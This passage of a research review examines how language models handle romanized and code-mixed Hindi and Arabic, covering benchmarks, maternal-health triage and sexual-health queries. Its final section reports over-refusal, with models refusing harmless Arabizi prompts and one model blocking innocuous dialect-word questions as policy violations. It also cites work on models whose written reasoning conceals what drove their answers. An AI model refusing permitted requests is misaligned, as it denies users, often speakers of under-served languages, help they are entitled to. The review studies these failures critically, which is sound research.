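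The paper also appears to contain a reporting error. Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-9B have identical results at every level (49.7, 44.3, 43.6 and 43.3), with the same spread across tasks. Their results with worked examples and their rates of replying in English are also identical. Models from two companies are very unlikely to match this closely by chance, so someone probably copied one model's results into the other two rows. The paper's conclusion gives the number of models as 17, which is the total without the two duplicates.

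Even so, the strongest models' losses of seven or eight points are probably real. With 700 English items, a score near 69% has a margin of error of about 3.4 points in either direction, and the comparison should be more precise than that because it uses versions of the same items. Llama-3.1-8B's loss of about two points could be noise.

### Hindi or mixing

A September 2026 study, *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026), compared Hinglish with Hindi as well as English and got very different results. Singh gave three small open models passages and asked a question about each, using 1,190 questions in English, 2,242 in Hindi and 2,242 in synthetic Hinglish. Singh made the Hinglish from the Hindi items, aiming to replace 40% of the nouns, verbs and other content words with English ones from a bilingual dictionary. Pronouns, postpositions and other function words stayed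 in Hindi.

Singh counted an answer as faithful if its words overlapped enough with a reference answer. The measure is the F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer. If the reference is "New Delhi" and the model answers "in New Delhi", P is 2/3, R is 1 and F1 is 0.8. An answer that scored 0.5 or more counted as faithful.

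| Model | English | Hindi | Synthetic Hinglish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4% | 24.2% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.5% | 3.3% | 5.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.9% | under 1% | under 1% |

All three models did far worse in Hindi than in English, but adding English words to the Hindi made almost no difference. This suggests that the difficulty is with Hindi rather than with mixing. The comparison between Hindi and Hinglish is also more reliable than the one between Hindi and English, because it uses the same 2,242 questions in both. The English set is about half that size, so many of the Hindi questions have no English counterpart.

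The size of the gap between English and Hindi is less certain. The reference answers to the Hindi questions are in Hindi, so a correct answer in English would score 0, and the models' instructions were in English and did not specify a language for the reply. Singh acknowledges that word overlap can penalize correct answers but expects this to affect all three conditions about equally. That seems unlikely, because a model has little reason to answer an English question in Hindi. Mistral-7B gave only 17 faithful answers to the 2,242 Hindi questions, even though the answers were in the passages. Replies in the wrong language would explain this better than a near-total failure to understand Hindi.

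The Hinglish items in this study seem to be Devanagari sentences with English words inserted, which is not how most people write Hinglish. Singh describes no conversion to Latin letters and treats the Hindi and Hinglish items as sharing a script. The study is evidence about the effect of mixing languages, but it does not show how much writing the items in Latin script would add to the loss of accuracy.

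Singh's main experiment tested whether a simple classifier could detect unfaithful answers from a model's internal activity. Classifiers were scored by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random unfaithful answer above a random faithful one, where 0.5 is chance. Those trained on Hindi scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on Hinglish, and those trained on English scored between 0.88 and 0.94. If many "unfaithful" answers were just in English, the Hindi-trained classifiers may partly have learned to recognize the language of the reply. This is much less of a concern for the English-trained classifiers, so warning systems built for English may well work on mixed text too.

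The difference between Singh's result and Indi-RomCoM's may come from the direction of mixing. Sheth and colleagues cite evidence that foreign words in an English text tend to lower a model's performance, while English words in another language often raise it. Das and colleagues put Indian words into English sentences, while Singh put English words into Hindi ones. The loan request is like Singh's sentences, since it is in Hindi with one English word. The main disadvantage for someone who writes this way is probably the one all Hindi writers face, plus any effect of the Latin script. The study of health messages in the next section measures the script's effect directly.

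### Translating Arabizi

Tests of Arabizi are smaller but use more natural text. For *Arabizi vs LLMs*, Al Almaoui, Bouillon and Hengchen (2025) collected WhatsApp conversations from 31 people in Lebanon, Egypt and Algeria. A professional translator put 671 short segments of these conversations into English and Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language. Seven models then translated the same segments, with prompts that named the dialect and gave zero, one or two examples.

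The main automatic measure was BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how much its words and phrases overlap with those of a reference translation. GPT-4o did best, scoring 20.2 for English and 10.1 for Arabic when the prompt included one example. Jais, a model built for Arabic and English, came last and often added anger or violence to neutral messages. Llama 3 sometimes put Cyrillic or Chinese characters into its Arabic.

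Two translators also rated the adequacy of one randomly chosen machine translation of each segment, based on how much of the meaning came through (1 = none, 2 = little, 3 = much, 4 = most, 5 = all). The last column of this table comes from adding up the word counts in the study.

| Dialect | Average BLEU | Adequacy in English (two raters) | Adequacy in Arabic (two raters) | Foreign or mixed words |
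|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 9.6 | 2.1, 2.7 | 2.5, 2.9 | 3% |
| Lebanese | 7.5 | 2.2, 2.4 | 2.4, 2.7 | 10% |
| Algerian | 4.2 | 1.9, 2.3 | 2.2, 2.3 | 11% |

Raters placed the average translation between conveying little of the meaning and conveying much of it. The ratings cover all seven models, including the weakest, so their average understates GPT-4o's performance.

Al Almaoui and colleagues conclude from the automatic scores that models translate Arabizi better into English than into Arabic. But both of their raters gave the Arabic translations higher average adequacy for every dialect, though for Algerian one rater's difference was tiny. BLEU scores for two target languages are not really comparable, since Arabic puts in one word what English often spreads over several, and one wrong ending makes the whole word a mismatch. The raters' judgment is better evidence here, even though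 they agreed with each other only moderately on adequacy.

Al Almaoui and colleagues suggest that models do poorly on Algerian because their training data contains little Algerian text. They also attribute the poor results partly to heavy mixing with French and other languages, but this explanation fits the numbers less well, since the Lebanese messages contained almost as many foreign words and models translated them considerably better.

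The study has no version of the messages in Arabic script, so the poor scores could come from the dialects, the Latin letters, or the shortness of the messages, which average between four and seven words. The models also had some help because the prompts included the dialect, which few people state before asking an assistant a question.

### Two tests of Tunisian Arabic

For *How Well Do LLMs Understand Tunisian Arabic?*, Mahdi (2025) collected 100 social media comments in Tunizi, the Tunisian form of Arabizi. One comment, "el padel paddeli hyeti" ("Padel changed my life"), seems to pun on the name of the sport and the Arabic verb for "change". Mahdi wrote out each comment in Arabic script, translated it into English and labeled its sentiment. Seven models then did the same three tasks.

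| Model | Character error rate, conversion to Arabic script | METEOR, translation into English | Accuracy, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.15 | 0.45 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 50% |
| Grok 3 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 51% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.26 | 0.37 | 60% |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 1.29 | 0.10 | 41% |
| Qwen 3 | 3.16 | 0.09 | 44% |

The character error rate is the number of corrections needed per character of the reference. A rate above 1 usually means the model wrote far more text than the reference contains, so Qwen 3's rate of 3.16 may come from added explanations rather than misread letters. METEOR scores a translation against a reference on a scale from 0 to 1 and gives credit for synonyms and related word forms.

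The best models converted most of the letters correctly, but this did not guarantee that they interpreted the comment correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best at both conversion and translation, but it got the sentiment right only 46% of the time, compared with 37% for answering "positive" every time. With 100 comments, the margin of error on each accuracy is about 10 points, so these differences are rough. One person supplied all the labels, so some of the errors may be reasonable disagreements about tone.

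Mahdi's data includes each comment in both Arabizi and Arabic script. Mahdi did not report a direct comparison between the scripts, but a researcher could make one just by asking the models to translate the Arabic-script versions too and comparing the scores.

*TounsiBench* (Ben Hassine, Arrak and colleagues, 2025) is closer to real use of an assistant, but it contains no Arabizi because all 744 of its requests are in Arabic script. Of these, 417 came from 48 native speakers and 327 were translated from an English collection. One is about whether the spice mix *ras el hanout* can go into couscous with beef. Ten models answered the requests, with an added instruction to use Tunisian Arabic.

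Human raters compared 900 pairs of answers, and GPT-4o then judged all 33,480 pairs. GPT-4o ranked itself first for quality, correctness and relevance. A model may favor its own answers, but the human raters also ranked GPT-4o first on all three. The rankings do not show how often any model was right, because a model can win a comparison by giving the less bad of two answers.

The human raters also scored each answer from 0 (no Tunisian Arabic) to 2 (entirely Tunisian). GPT-4o averaged 1.80, Llama-3.3-70B 1.15 and Jais-13B 0.36. Many models struggled with the dialect even in its native script, so Latin letters may not explain all of the poor results on Tunizi. However, the two studies used different tasks and mostly different models.

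Leaving out Arabizi seriously limits TounsiBench. *Learning Word Representations for Tunisian Sentiment Analysis* (2020) cites a count of 1.2 million Tunisian social media comments in which 53% used Latin letters, 34% used Arabic script and 13% switched between the two. If Tunisians write to assistants in similar proportions, which they may not, TounsiBench represents only about a third of what they type.

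The three Arabic studies show that models from 2024 and 2025 had trouble with informal dialect in Arabizi. None of the studies reports results for the same content in both scripts, so they don't show how much better the models would have done on the same text in Arabic script.

### Laboratories' own scores

IndQA is one of the few laboratory benchmarks to treat Hinglish as a category of its own. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes 2,278 questions about Indian culture and everyday life in 12 languages, including Hinglish. A group of 261 experts helped create the questions and the criteria for a good answer, and a model checks each answer against those criteria. The experts wrote the Hinglish questions directly instead of converting them from Hindi, which should make them more natural than the items in Indi-RomCoM. OpenAI's description does not state which script the Hinglish questions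 use.

Adda247, an Indian exam-preparation site, reports that GPT-5 scored 34.9% overall, about 45% in Hindi and about 44% in Hinglish. The questions differ from language to language, and OpenAI warns against using the scores to compare languages, so the similar scores don't show that GPT-5 handles Hindi and Hinglish equally well. The Hinglish questions could have been easier, which would hide a real gap.

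OpenAI kept only questions that most of its strongest models at the time had failed to answer acceptably, so the low scores also don't mean that GPT-5 fails most ordinary questions in Hinglish. This selection makes the benchmark useful for its stated purpose of tracking progress from one model to the next. To compare scripts or languages, OpenAI would need to ask the same questions in Hindi, Hinglish and English.

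The newest models tested are Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Anthropic and Google have since released newer generations. The Arabizi translation study used older models, from 2024. Current assistants very likely get more of these tasks right, but the gap with English may not have closed. In Indi-RomCoM, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 17 points higher than the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo on the most heavily mixed items, but it lost almost as much relative to English, 7.5 points compared with 8.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

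## Misread intent in health messages

The tests in the previous section did not isolate the effect of script. Khullar and colleagues directly compared native-script and romanized messages in triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Misreading a message during triage can be dangerous.

### The triage test

Of the 3,153 WhatsApp messages sent to an Indian maternal-health organization, 1,774 are romanized and 1,058 are in native script, across six languages, and 321 are in English. Human annotators gave each message one of three labels. An *emergency* describes symptoms that need, or could plausibly need, urgent attention. A *non-emergency* clearly needs none, like most questions about diet or sleep. *Insufficient information* is for messages too vague to judge, such as "I am a BP [blood pressure] patient". About 75 messages (2.4%) belong in this last group. An independent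 relabeling of 200 messages matched the first labels 87.5% of the time, so even an excellent model would not get a perfect score.

Khullar and colleagues gave the messages to eight models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-80B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mixtral and Sarvam-M. The prompt contained triage rules and a list of emergency symptoms, and each model returned a label and a short explanation. In a trial on 500 messages, GPT-4o caught 61% of emergencies with this prompt and 53% with a simpler one.

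The main score is weighted F1, which applies the F1 formula from the previous section to labels instead of words. For a given label, P is now the share of messages a model put there that belong there, and R is the share of messages belonging there that the model found. The scores for the three labels are then averaged by size:

weighted F1 = Σ (nₖ / n) × F1ₖ

Here nₖ is the number of messages whose true label is k, and n is the total.

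The five best models (GPT-4o, Claude, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 and Qwen3-80B) scored in the high 70s to low 80s. All eight models did worst on romanized messages, where the best five scored 1 to 8 points lower than on native-script messages. Sarvam-M, which Sarvam AI built for Indian languages, lost almost 7 points.

Khullar and colleagues break the scores down by language for two of the models.

| Language | GPT-4o, native | GPT-4o, romanized | Qwen3-80B, native | Qwen3-80B, romanized |
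|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 82.6 | 79.9 | 82.0 | 77.8 |
| Punjabi | 86.5 | 78.3 | 85.0 | 73.5 |
| Telugu | 81.5 | 73.1 | 77.6 | 66.6 |
| Nepali | 80.7 | 71.8 | 80.1 | 68.3 |
| Kannada | 77.8 | 75.0 | 81.8 | 59.5 |
| Marathi | 68.6 | 64.9 | 67.4 | 55.9 |
| All messages | 78.5 | 75.9 | 78.2 | 70.5 |

The overall figures understate the gap between scripts because the native-script and romanized messages have different mixes of languages. GPT-4o scored 2.6 points lower on romanized messages overall, but it lost more than that in every language. Marathi, the hardest language for both models, makes up 24% of the native-script messages and only 9% of the romanized ones, while Hindi makes up 15% and 40% respectively. If the native-script messages had the same mix as the romanized ones, GPT-4o would score about 81 on them and Qwen3-80B about 80, which would widen the gaps to roughly 5 and 10 points.

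### Too little information

The romanized messages also drew a different kind of error. This table gives the average for GPT-4o, Claude, Qwen3-80B and DeepSeek-V3, in percent.

| True label → model's label | English | Native script | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency → emergency | 68.1 | 66.8 | 65.4 |
| Emergency → non-emergency | 16.1 | 21.2 | 15.3 |
| Emergency → insufficient information | 15.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
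| Non-emergency → non-emergency | 77.3 | 83.4 | 67.4 |
| Non-emergency → emergency | 2.5 | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| Non-emergency → insufficient information | 20.2 | 12.8 | 25.2 |

The models labeled a quarter of romanized non-emergency messages "insufficient information," about twice the rate for native-script ones. Weighted F1 understates this shift because these errors lower recall for non-emergencies but barely affect precision for either of the two large groups. The share of wrong labels shows the difference more clearly. GPT-4o mislabeled 26% of native-script messages and 32% of romanized ones, and Claude mislabeled 21% and 29%.

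One of these errors was GPT-4o's label of "insufficient information" for the question about the eighth month of pregnancy, "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye". Its explanation called the message too vague, but also correctly described it as a general inquiry about what to do or avoid at eight months. GPT-4o chose "non-emergency" for another woman's question in Marathi script about what care to take in the eighth month, and for the English message "8month pregnancy tips". All three explanations noted that the message mentioned no urgent symptoms. GPT-4o treated this as a missing detail in the first case and as a sign of a routine question in the other two.

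The instructions may have contributed to these errors. At least three of the four prompts that Khullar and colleagues tried define insufficient information as including "vague, incomplete, or poorly written messages". A model could easily treat *krna* and *chaiye* as poor writing. One of those prompts also applies the label to messages too vague to match any symptoms. A clear question about routine care also matches no symptoms, so Claude may sometimes have given it this label by mistake. The phrase "can be matched" appeared 50 times in Claude's explanations for wrong labels on romanized messages and never in its explanations for correct labels. The same instructions applied to native-script messages, so they can't explain the gap alone, but a clearer definition might shrink it.

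Khullar and colleagues argue more broadly, based on the wording of the explanations, that models cite vagueness when they get romanized messages wrong but discuss the medical content when they get native-script messages wrong. Their word counts support this only weakly. GPT-4o's explanations for its native-script errors also cite missing details, with "lacks details" appearing 45 times, compared with 3 times in explanations for correct labels. The medical phrases the researchers cite, such as "chest indrawing", occur only five or six times each.

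The harm from labeling a message "insufficient information" depends on what the health service does next. If it asks a follow-up question, a woman who wanted pregnancy advice loses a little time, but the delay may be dangerous for a woman with an emergency. The share of emergencies given this label rises from 11.9% in native script to 19.4% in romanized text. However, the models were less likely to dismiss an emergency as a non-emergency when it was romanized, and that is probably the worst error.

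These two changes almost cancel out, so the share of emergencies that models caught barely differs between scripts. The mix of languages differs between scripts, which again hides some of the gap. GPT-4o caught 75% of emergencies in Devanagari Hindi and 70% in romanized Hindi, and Qwen3-80B caught 79% and 65%. Both models also caught a smaller share of emergencies in romanized text than in native script in Punjabi, Telugu and Nepali. In Marathi, GPT-4o caught more in romanized text (52%) than in native script (39%). These figures are rough because each language has few emergencies, but the similar overall rates should not reassure a service whose users mostly write romanized Hindi.

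### Whether the script is responsible

Different people wrote the native-script and romanized messages. Those who type in Latin letters could be younger, write more hastily or ask about different things. The English results suggest that content matters somewhat, since models classified 20.2% of English non-emergencies as having insufficient information, considerably more than in native script.

To hold content constant, Khullar and colleagues built a parallel set from HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. They used GPT-4o to translate 453 prompts, which physicians had sorted into emergent, conditionally emergent and non-emergent cases, into the six languages in both native and romanized script. Five models scored an average of 5.4 points lower on the romanized versions. Claude scored about 3 points lower, close to its drop on the real messages. The gaps for Hindi and Punjabi were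 smaller than in the real data, but those for Kannada and Telugu remained large.

This is good evidence that a script gap exists even when content is the same, though the measured gap could be too large or too small. A machine wrote the romanized text, and according to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, most HealthBench conversations were already synthetic. In *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, annotators found that short Bengali sentences romanized by a model were often close to how native speakers write, but that text mixing Bengali and English often sounded bookish. Real users drop vowels and shorten words, so tidy machine spelling may make the task too easy. The smaller gap for Hindi fits this explanation. But if GPT-4o romanizes Kannada badly, models would lose points because of mistakes that no Kannada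 speaker would make.

A second experiment used script normalization on the real messages. GPT-4o converted the romanized ones to native script or translated them into English, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-80B then labeled the results.

| Messages | GPT-4o | Qwen3-80B |
|---|---|---|
| Native script, unchanged | 78.5 | 78.2 |
| Romanized, unchanged | 75.9 | 70.5 |
| Native script, translated into English | 77.9 | 75.1 |
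| Romanized, translated into English | 78.9 | 77.1 |
| Romanized, converted to native script | 80.1 | 78.0 |

Converting romanized messages to native script raised GPT-4o's score by 4.2 points and Qwen3-80B's by 7.5. Khullar and colleagues conclude that this conversion recovers most of the gap between romanized and native-script messages. In the raw scores, it closes nearly all of the gap for Qwen3-80B and puts GPT-4o above its native-script score. After adjusting for the mix of languages, it closes about four-fifths of the gap for each model, which still supports their conclusion. Translation into English helped less, perhaps because it loses some of the meaning. It lowered Qwen3-80B's score on native-script messages by 3.1 points.

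The models label the converted messages much more accurately than the Latin-letter originals, though the writers, symptoms and questions are the same. This is good evidence against the objection that the accuracy gap arises because different people wrote the messages. But the experiment doesn't show that Latin letters alone are the problem, because GPT-4o presumably also standardized irregular spellings. Qwen3-80B's gain may also partly reflect GPT-4o's better reading of the messages.

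GPT-4o labeled romanized messages more accurately after converting them to native script itself. The original messages therefore usually contained the information it needed, but it didn't make full use of that information when it labeled them directly.

### Understanding a message and acting on it

Khullar and colleagues also measured how stable the labels are. They ran Qwen3-32B, a smaller relative of Qwen3-80B, on each message at five temperatures between 0 and 1, where temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. A message counts as a flip if its label changes between temperatures, for example from emergency to non-emergency, and the flip rate is the share of messages that flip. For the real messages, they left out the insufficient-information label because models often default to it when uncertain.

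Labels flipped more often for romanized messages than for native-script ones in both the real and the parallel data. Because the experiment varied only the temperature, this shows that the model's choice between labels was less stable for romanized text. Khullar and colleagues interpret it as evidence that small differences in spelling can change the outcome, but the experiment did not test that. The four best models also agreed less often on romanized messages, all giving the same label to 56.8% of them, compared with 66.5% of native-script messages.

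The next experiment tried to separate failures to understand a message from failures to choose the right label. Qwen3-32B wrote out its reasoning in English before choosing a label, and a second language model judged whether the reasoning captured the main clinical meaning. The judge's instructions give an example of a misunderstanding in which a Punjabi speaker writes in Latin letters that she is seven months pregnant and can't feel the baby moving, but the reasoning describes a seven-month-old baby who isn't moving. If the model had understood her but still chosen the wrong label, the error would count as a triage failure.

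Of the 453 possible pairs in each language, Khullar and colleagues then kept only those for which the judge found adequate understanding in both scripts.

| Language | Pairs kept | Native script | Romanized | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 364 | 76.5 | 74.5 | −2.0 |
| Punjabi | 324 | 72.3 | 73.1 | +0.8 |
| Marathi | 263 | 72.6 | 63.7 | −8.9 |
| Nepali | 257 | 75.7 | 71.0 | −4.7 |
| Telugu | 174 | 73.7 | 72.7 | −1.0 |
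| Kannada | 145 | 79.1 | 67.9 | −11.2 |
| All six | 1,527 | 74.8 | 70.9 | −3.8 |

Qwen3-32B seems to fail in different ways depending on the language. Only 38% of the Telugu pairs passed, but the two scripts scored almost equally in those that did, so the model's difficulty with Telugu is mainly comprehension. In Marathi, 58% of pairs passed, but the loss was still almost 9 points, which suggests that the label was the bigger problem. The model did badly on both comprehension and labeling in Kannada. In Hindi, it understood most pairs and the remaining loss was small. These pass rates are only a rough guide to how well the model reads romanized text, since a pair also fails if the model misunderstands the native-script version.

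An overall difference of 3.8 points is probably real with this many pairs, although the same 453 prompts recur across languages. The figures for single languages are much less certain. Each Kannada score, based on 145 pairs, has a margin of error of around 7 points. The judge also makes mistakes, agreeing with a human on 86% of the reasoning samples both checked but on only 75% of the Nepali ones. Its instructions allowed slight distortions and missing minor details, so poorer understanding could still explain part of the remaining gap.

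In one example of a triage failure, a patient who had colon surgery three days ago reports stomach pain and a fever, and asks what to do. Physicians labeled the case emergent, and Qwen3-32B chose the same label for the native-script version. For the romanized Hindi version, its reasoning included every important fact and listed the symptoms as red flags, but the model chose conditionally emergent because the severity was unclear. This is only an illustration, since Khullar and colleagues ran the model with some randomness and the label might have changed on another run.

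Written reasoning also does not reliably show what determined the label. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models followed a hint in the prompt but often did not mention it in their reasoning. It also cites evidence that a model can keep reasoning long after it has settled on an answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a more encouraging result, in which models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than other models, but that work tested only one kind of hint. Qwen3-32B could therefore summarize a message correctly while something else about the text, such as its spelling, influenced the label. The short explanations in the main test, including GPT-4o's for the eighth-month question, are even weaker evidence because the models wrote them after choosing their labels.

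The normalization result, which doesn't depend on written reasoning, also suggests that models make poor use of what they can read in romanized messages. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compared language models with clinicians on English patient cases rewritten in different styles, asking for example whether the patient could manage at home. The models changed their recommendations more than the clinicians did when the style changed but the clinical facts did not. This makes it more plausible that a model's decision can depend on how a message is written, though none of the rewrites changed the script.

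### The estimate of 2 million errors

Khullar and colleagues warn that the script gap could cause nearly 2 million extra triage errors at their partner organization alone. They start from the 41 million caregivers and patients its programs have reached since 2014, assume that 56% write in romanized form, and apply an average penalty of about 8.5%:

41,000,000 × 0.56 × 0.085 ≈ 1,950,000

The penalty is reasonable if it means extra wrong labels. On romanized messages, GPT-4o's error rate was 6.7 percentage points higher and Claude's was 8 points higher, which would add about 1.5 million and 1.8 million errors respectively. The 56% figure is less certain because it is an average across the languages of a stratified sample.

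The estimate of extra errors depends most on the number of people assumed. The calculation assumes that 41 million people each send exactly one message and that a language model sorts every one. But that figure counts everyone the organization's programs have reached, not chatbot users. The same formula gives about 6,300 extra errors for the roughly 133,000 conversations from which the researchers drew their sample. If the service grew and people wrote often, the total could exceed 2 million. Many of these errors would be routine questions sorted under "insufficient information", so the total is not a count of missed emergencies.

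### Hinglish questions about sexual health

*Understanding User Intent in Code-Mixed Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (Dey, Manvi S and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can identify what a person is asking about. The questions came from a chatbot that the Myna Mahila Foundation, a women's health organization, piloted with 488 women in informal settlements in Mumbai between October 2023 and December 2024. After removing near-duplicates, greetings and questions of fewer than three words, the researchers had 4,161 left, averaging almost 11 words each.

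All the messages were in Latin letters. About 62% were romanized Hindi, often with English loanwords such as *periods*, and 38% mixed the two languages more thoroughly. The spelling was sometimes hard to read, as in "Det ke pahele piryat q aata hai", which asks why periods come before the expected date. *Det* is "date", *piryat* is "period" and *q* stands for *kyun*, "why". The women could also speak their questions, so a transcription program may have produced some of the text.

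Two annotators sorted the questions into 8 topics and 40 subtopics. Dey and colleagues then asked 15 models to do the same, giving them the list of categories but not the detailed definitions the annotators had used. The main measure, hierarchical F1, gives half credit for the right topic with the wrong subtopic. When every answer has one topic and one subtopic, this score equals the average of the two accuracies in this table.

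| Model | Topic correct | Topic and subtopic correct | Hierarchical F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.6% | 68.3% | 0.784 |
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 67.5% | 0.779 |
| Sarvam-M | 86.7% | 64.7% | 0.757 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.1% | 63.9% | 0.745 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 85.3% | 63.0% | 0.742 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.9% | 49.1% | 0.630 |
| Krutrim-2 | 73.1% | 38.6% | 0.558 |
| Airavata | 58.1% | 22.6% | 0.404 |

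GPT-5 usually recognized the general topic but got the subtopic, or the topic itself, wrong for almost a third of the questions. Its small lead over GPT-4o is within the margin of error. Sarvam-M did nearly as well, while Krutrim-2 and Airavata, which also target Indian languages, did much worse. Dey and colleagues credit Sarvam-M's training data more than its size, but it has twice as many parameters as the next largest Indian model they tested, so the comparison can't separate the effects of data and size.

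Some errors reversed what the woman wanted. One woman asked what to do because she and her partner had been trying to conceive ("bacha rukhne ke liye try kar rahe hai") for a year without success. The phrase *bacha rukna* means to conceive, but *rukna* alone means "to stop", and four of the six models in the detailed error analysis misclassified her question as being about preventing pregnancy. GPT-5 and Claude interpreted it correctly. The same four models also misread "Safaiya kaise karwate hain?" as a question about hygiene or other matters. It uses a word for cleaning that is a common euphemism for abortion. All six models wrongly labeled a question about "test tube" treatment (in vitro fertilization) as family planning or sterilization.

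Other errors are more debatable. Most models misclassified "How long do sperm stay alive?", which the annotators had placed under reproductive anatomy but a reader could reasonably connect with contraception or pregnancy. Dey and colleagues acknowledge that some questions fit several categories, so the 32% error rate for GPT-5 overstates how often it misunderstood someone.

The study's results agree with Khullar and colleagues' finding that models often identify the general topic of a romanized message but get finer distinctions wrong. The study can't confirm the script gap because it has no native-script or English versions of the questions. The worst misreadings came from idioms, which would probably cause errors in Devanagari too. Converting the 4,161 questions to Devanagari and running the models again would show how many of the errors depend on script.

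Neither study examined the answers that people would receive. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries*, Sharma, Khadka and colleagues (2026) had health experts rate chatbot replies to people in Nepal, most of whom wrote in romanized Nepali. The main data comes from GPT-3.5 in 2023 and 2024, but the researchers also tested GPT-4 on 100 of the questions. The experts rated 50 of its replies accurate, 21 inaccurate and the rest in between. Of the 21 inaccurate replies, 17 were in romanized Nepali to questions in romanized Nepali. GPT-4 did better when it answered such questions in Devanagari, but the paper does not report how many replies it gave in each script, so the error rates for each script are unknown. GPT-4 could evidently interpret at least some of the romanized questions, and for those, writing the answer in Latin letters may have been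 harder than interpreting the question.

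## Refusals of harmless requests

An assistant can understand a romanized message and still decline to answer it. If its safety training included little Hinglish or Arabizi, it could be too cautious with such messages or fail to apply its rules to them.

Few researchers have tested this directly. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, measured refusals of harmless requests in Arabizi, but there appears to be no comparable measurement for Hinglish. Most other evidence comes from languages written in their native scripts, and from Swahili and English, so it applies to romanized writing only by analogy. Much of this evidence also depends on what the researchers counted as a refusal.

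### What counts as a refusal

An assistant could fail to answer "Yeh loan ke liye mujhe kya karna padega?" ("What do I have to do for this loan?") in several ways.

| Kind of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Policy refusal | "I'm not allowed to help with loans." |
| Request for clarification | "Which loan do you mean?" |
| Claim that information is missing | "Your message is too vague to answer." |
| Failure to understand | A definition of the word *loan* |

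Only the policy refusal is clearly over-refusal. Asking which loan the person means is sensible, since that isn't clear from the message. The claim that information is missing resembles the "insufficient information" labels, described in the previous section, that models gave to clear health questions. Any of these replies would be part of a service gap if Hinglish writers got it more often, but only policy refusals suggest that safety rules are the cause.

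The wording of a refusal doesn't always show whether the model misread the request or treated it as dangerous. A model that reads Punjabi badly may respond to a harmless request with the same apology and refusal it gives to a dangerous one.

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, provide the clearest example of how much the definition of a refusal matters. They asked Gemma-3-12B to respond in one sentence to fragments such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of". They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of 13 phrases, including "I cannot", "I don't understand" and "please provide". This flagged 1,743 of 13,206 replies, or 13.2%. Only 38 of these, or 0.3% of all replies, were policy refusals. In the others, the model typically asked for the full prompt or more context, which is a fairly natural response to an incomplete sentence.

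Haq and Saldías defend the broad definition because the user has to do extra work either way. This is a good reason to count such replies when measuring service, but not to treat them as evidence of overactive safety rules. The definition can change which users seem worse off. The model gave 637 flagged replies when the user described himself as Black and 455 when he described himself as white, but only 7 and 15 of these, respectively, were policy refusals. Those numbers are too small for a firm comparison, but they don't suggest that policy refusals caused the gap in flagged replies.

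Some studies define refusal even more broadly. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked models to rewrite hateful posts in inoffensive language. They counted a reply as a refusal even when the model rewrote the post but added moral advice. Refusal rates from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

### The evidence on Arabizi

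Zbib and colleagues used 730 synthetic prompts, 520 of them harmless, to compare standard Arabic with Egyptian and Levantine dialect, Arabizi and text with typing errors. They tested five small open models, two of which (ALLaM and Fanar) specialize in Arabic. The table shows each model's refusal rate on the harmless Arabizi prompts and on 10,823 harmless prompts that people wrote, mostly in standard Arabic.

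| Model | Mostly standard Arabic, human-written | Arabizi, synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10.6% | 49.6% |
| ALLaM-7B | 19.4% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Fanar-1-9B | 28.8% | 3.3% |

The two columns use different prompts, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of script. But Zbib and colleagues also ran the synthetic prompts in standard Arabic, and they report that Llama and ALLaM refused more of the harmless ones when they were in Arabizi. This is the best available evidence that writing in Arabizi can itself lead to more refusals. It doesn't do so in every model, since Fanar refused very few harmless Arabizi prompts. The Egyptian and Levantine versions generally changed the models' behavior less than Arabizi did.

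The size of the effect is uncertain. Annotators judged 22 of 30 sampled Arabizi prompts natural or mostly natural, six unnatural, and two invalid or changed in meaning. The model that labeled replies as refusals or non-refusals also agreed with human labels less often on Arabizi (77.5%) than on the other forms (87.5% to 95%).

Labeling errors probably don't account for all the refusals by Llama and ALLaM. If the judge had often mislabeled ordinary replies to Arabizi as refusals, Fanar's refusal rate could hardly be as low as 3.3%. However, Llama and ALLaM may have given more confused replies that looked like refusals than Fanar did. Zbib and colleagues had human reviewers separate confused replies to harmful prompts from real refusals, but there were too few Arabizi examples to report separately.

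After further training on a mix of helpful answers and refusals, with the harmful examples in standard Arabic, Llama still refused 57.1% of the harmless Arabizi prompts and ALLaM refused 43.3%. Models may also miss harmful requests more often when people write them in romanized or mixed text.

These models are much weaker than current assistants, but newer ones can make similar mistakes. *Mizan* (Alseelawi and Aljumaily, 2026) tested 27 models on Iraqi Arabic. One recent model with strengthened safeguards consistently refused some harmless questions about the meaning of everyday Iraqi words, classifying them as policy violations. A typical question in this part of the test asks what *hassa* ("now") means in a sentence.

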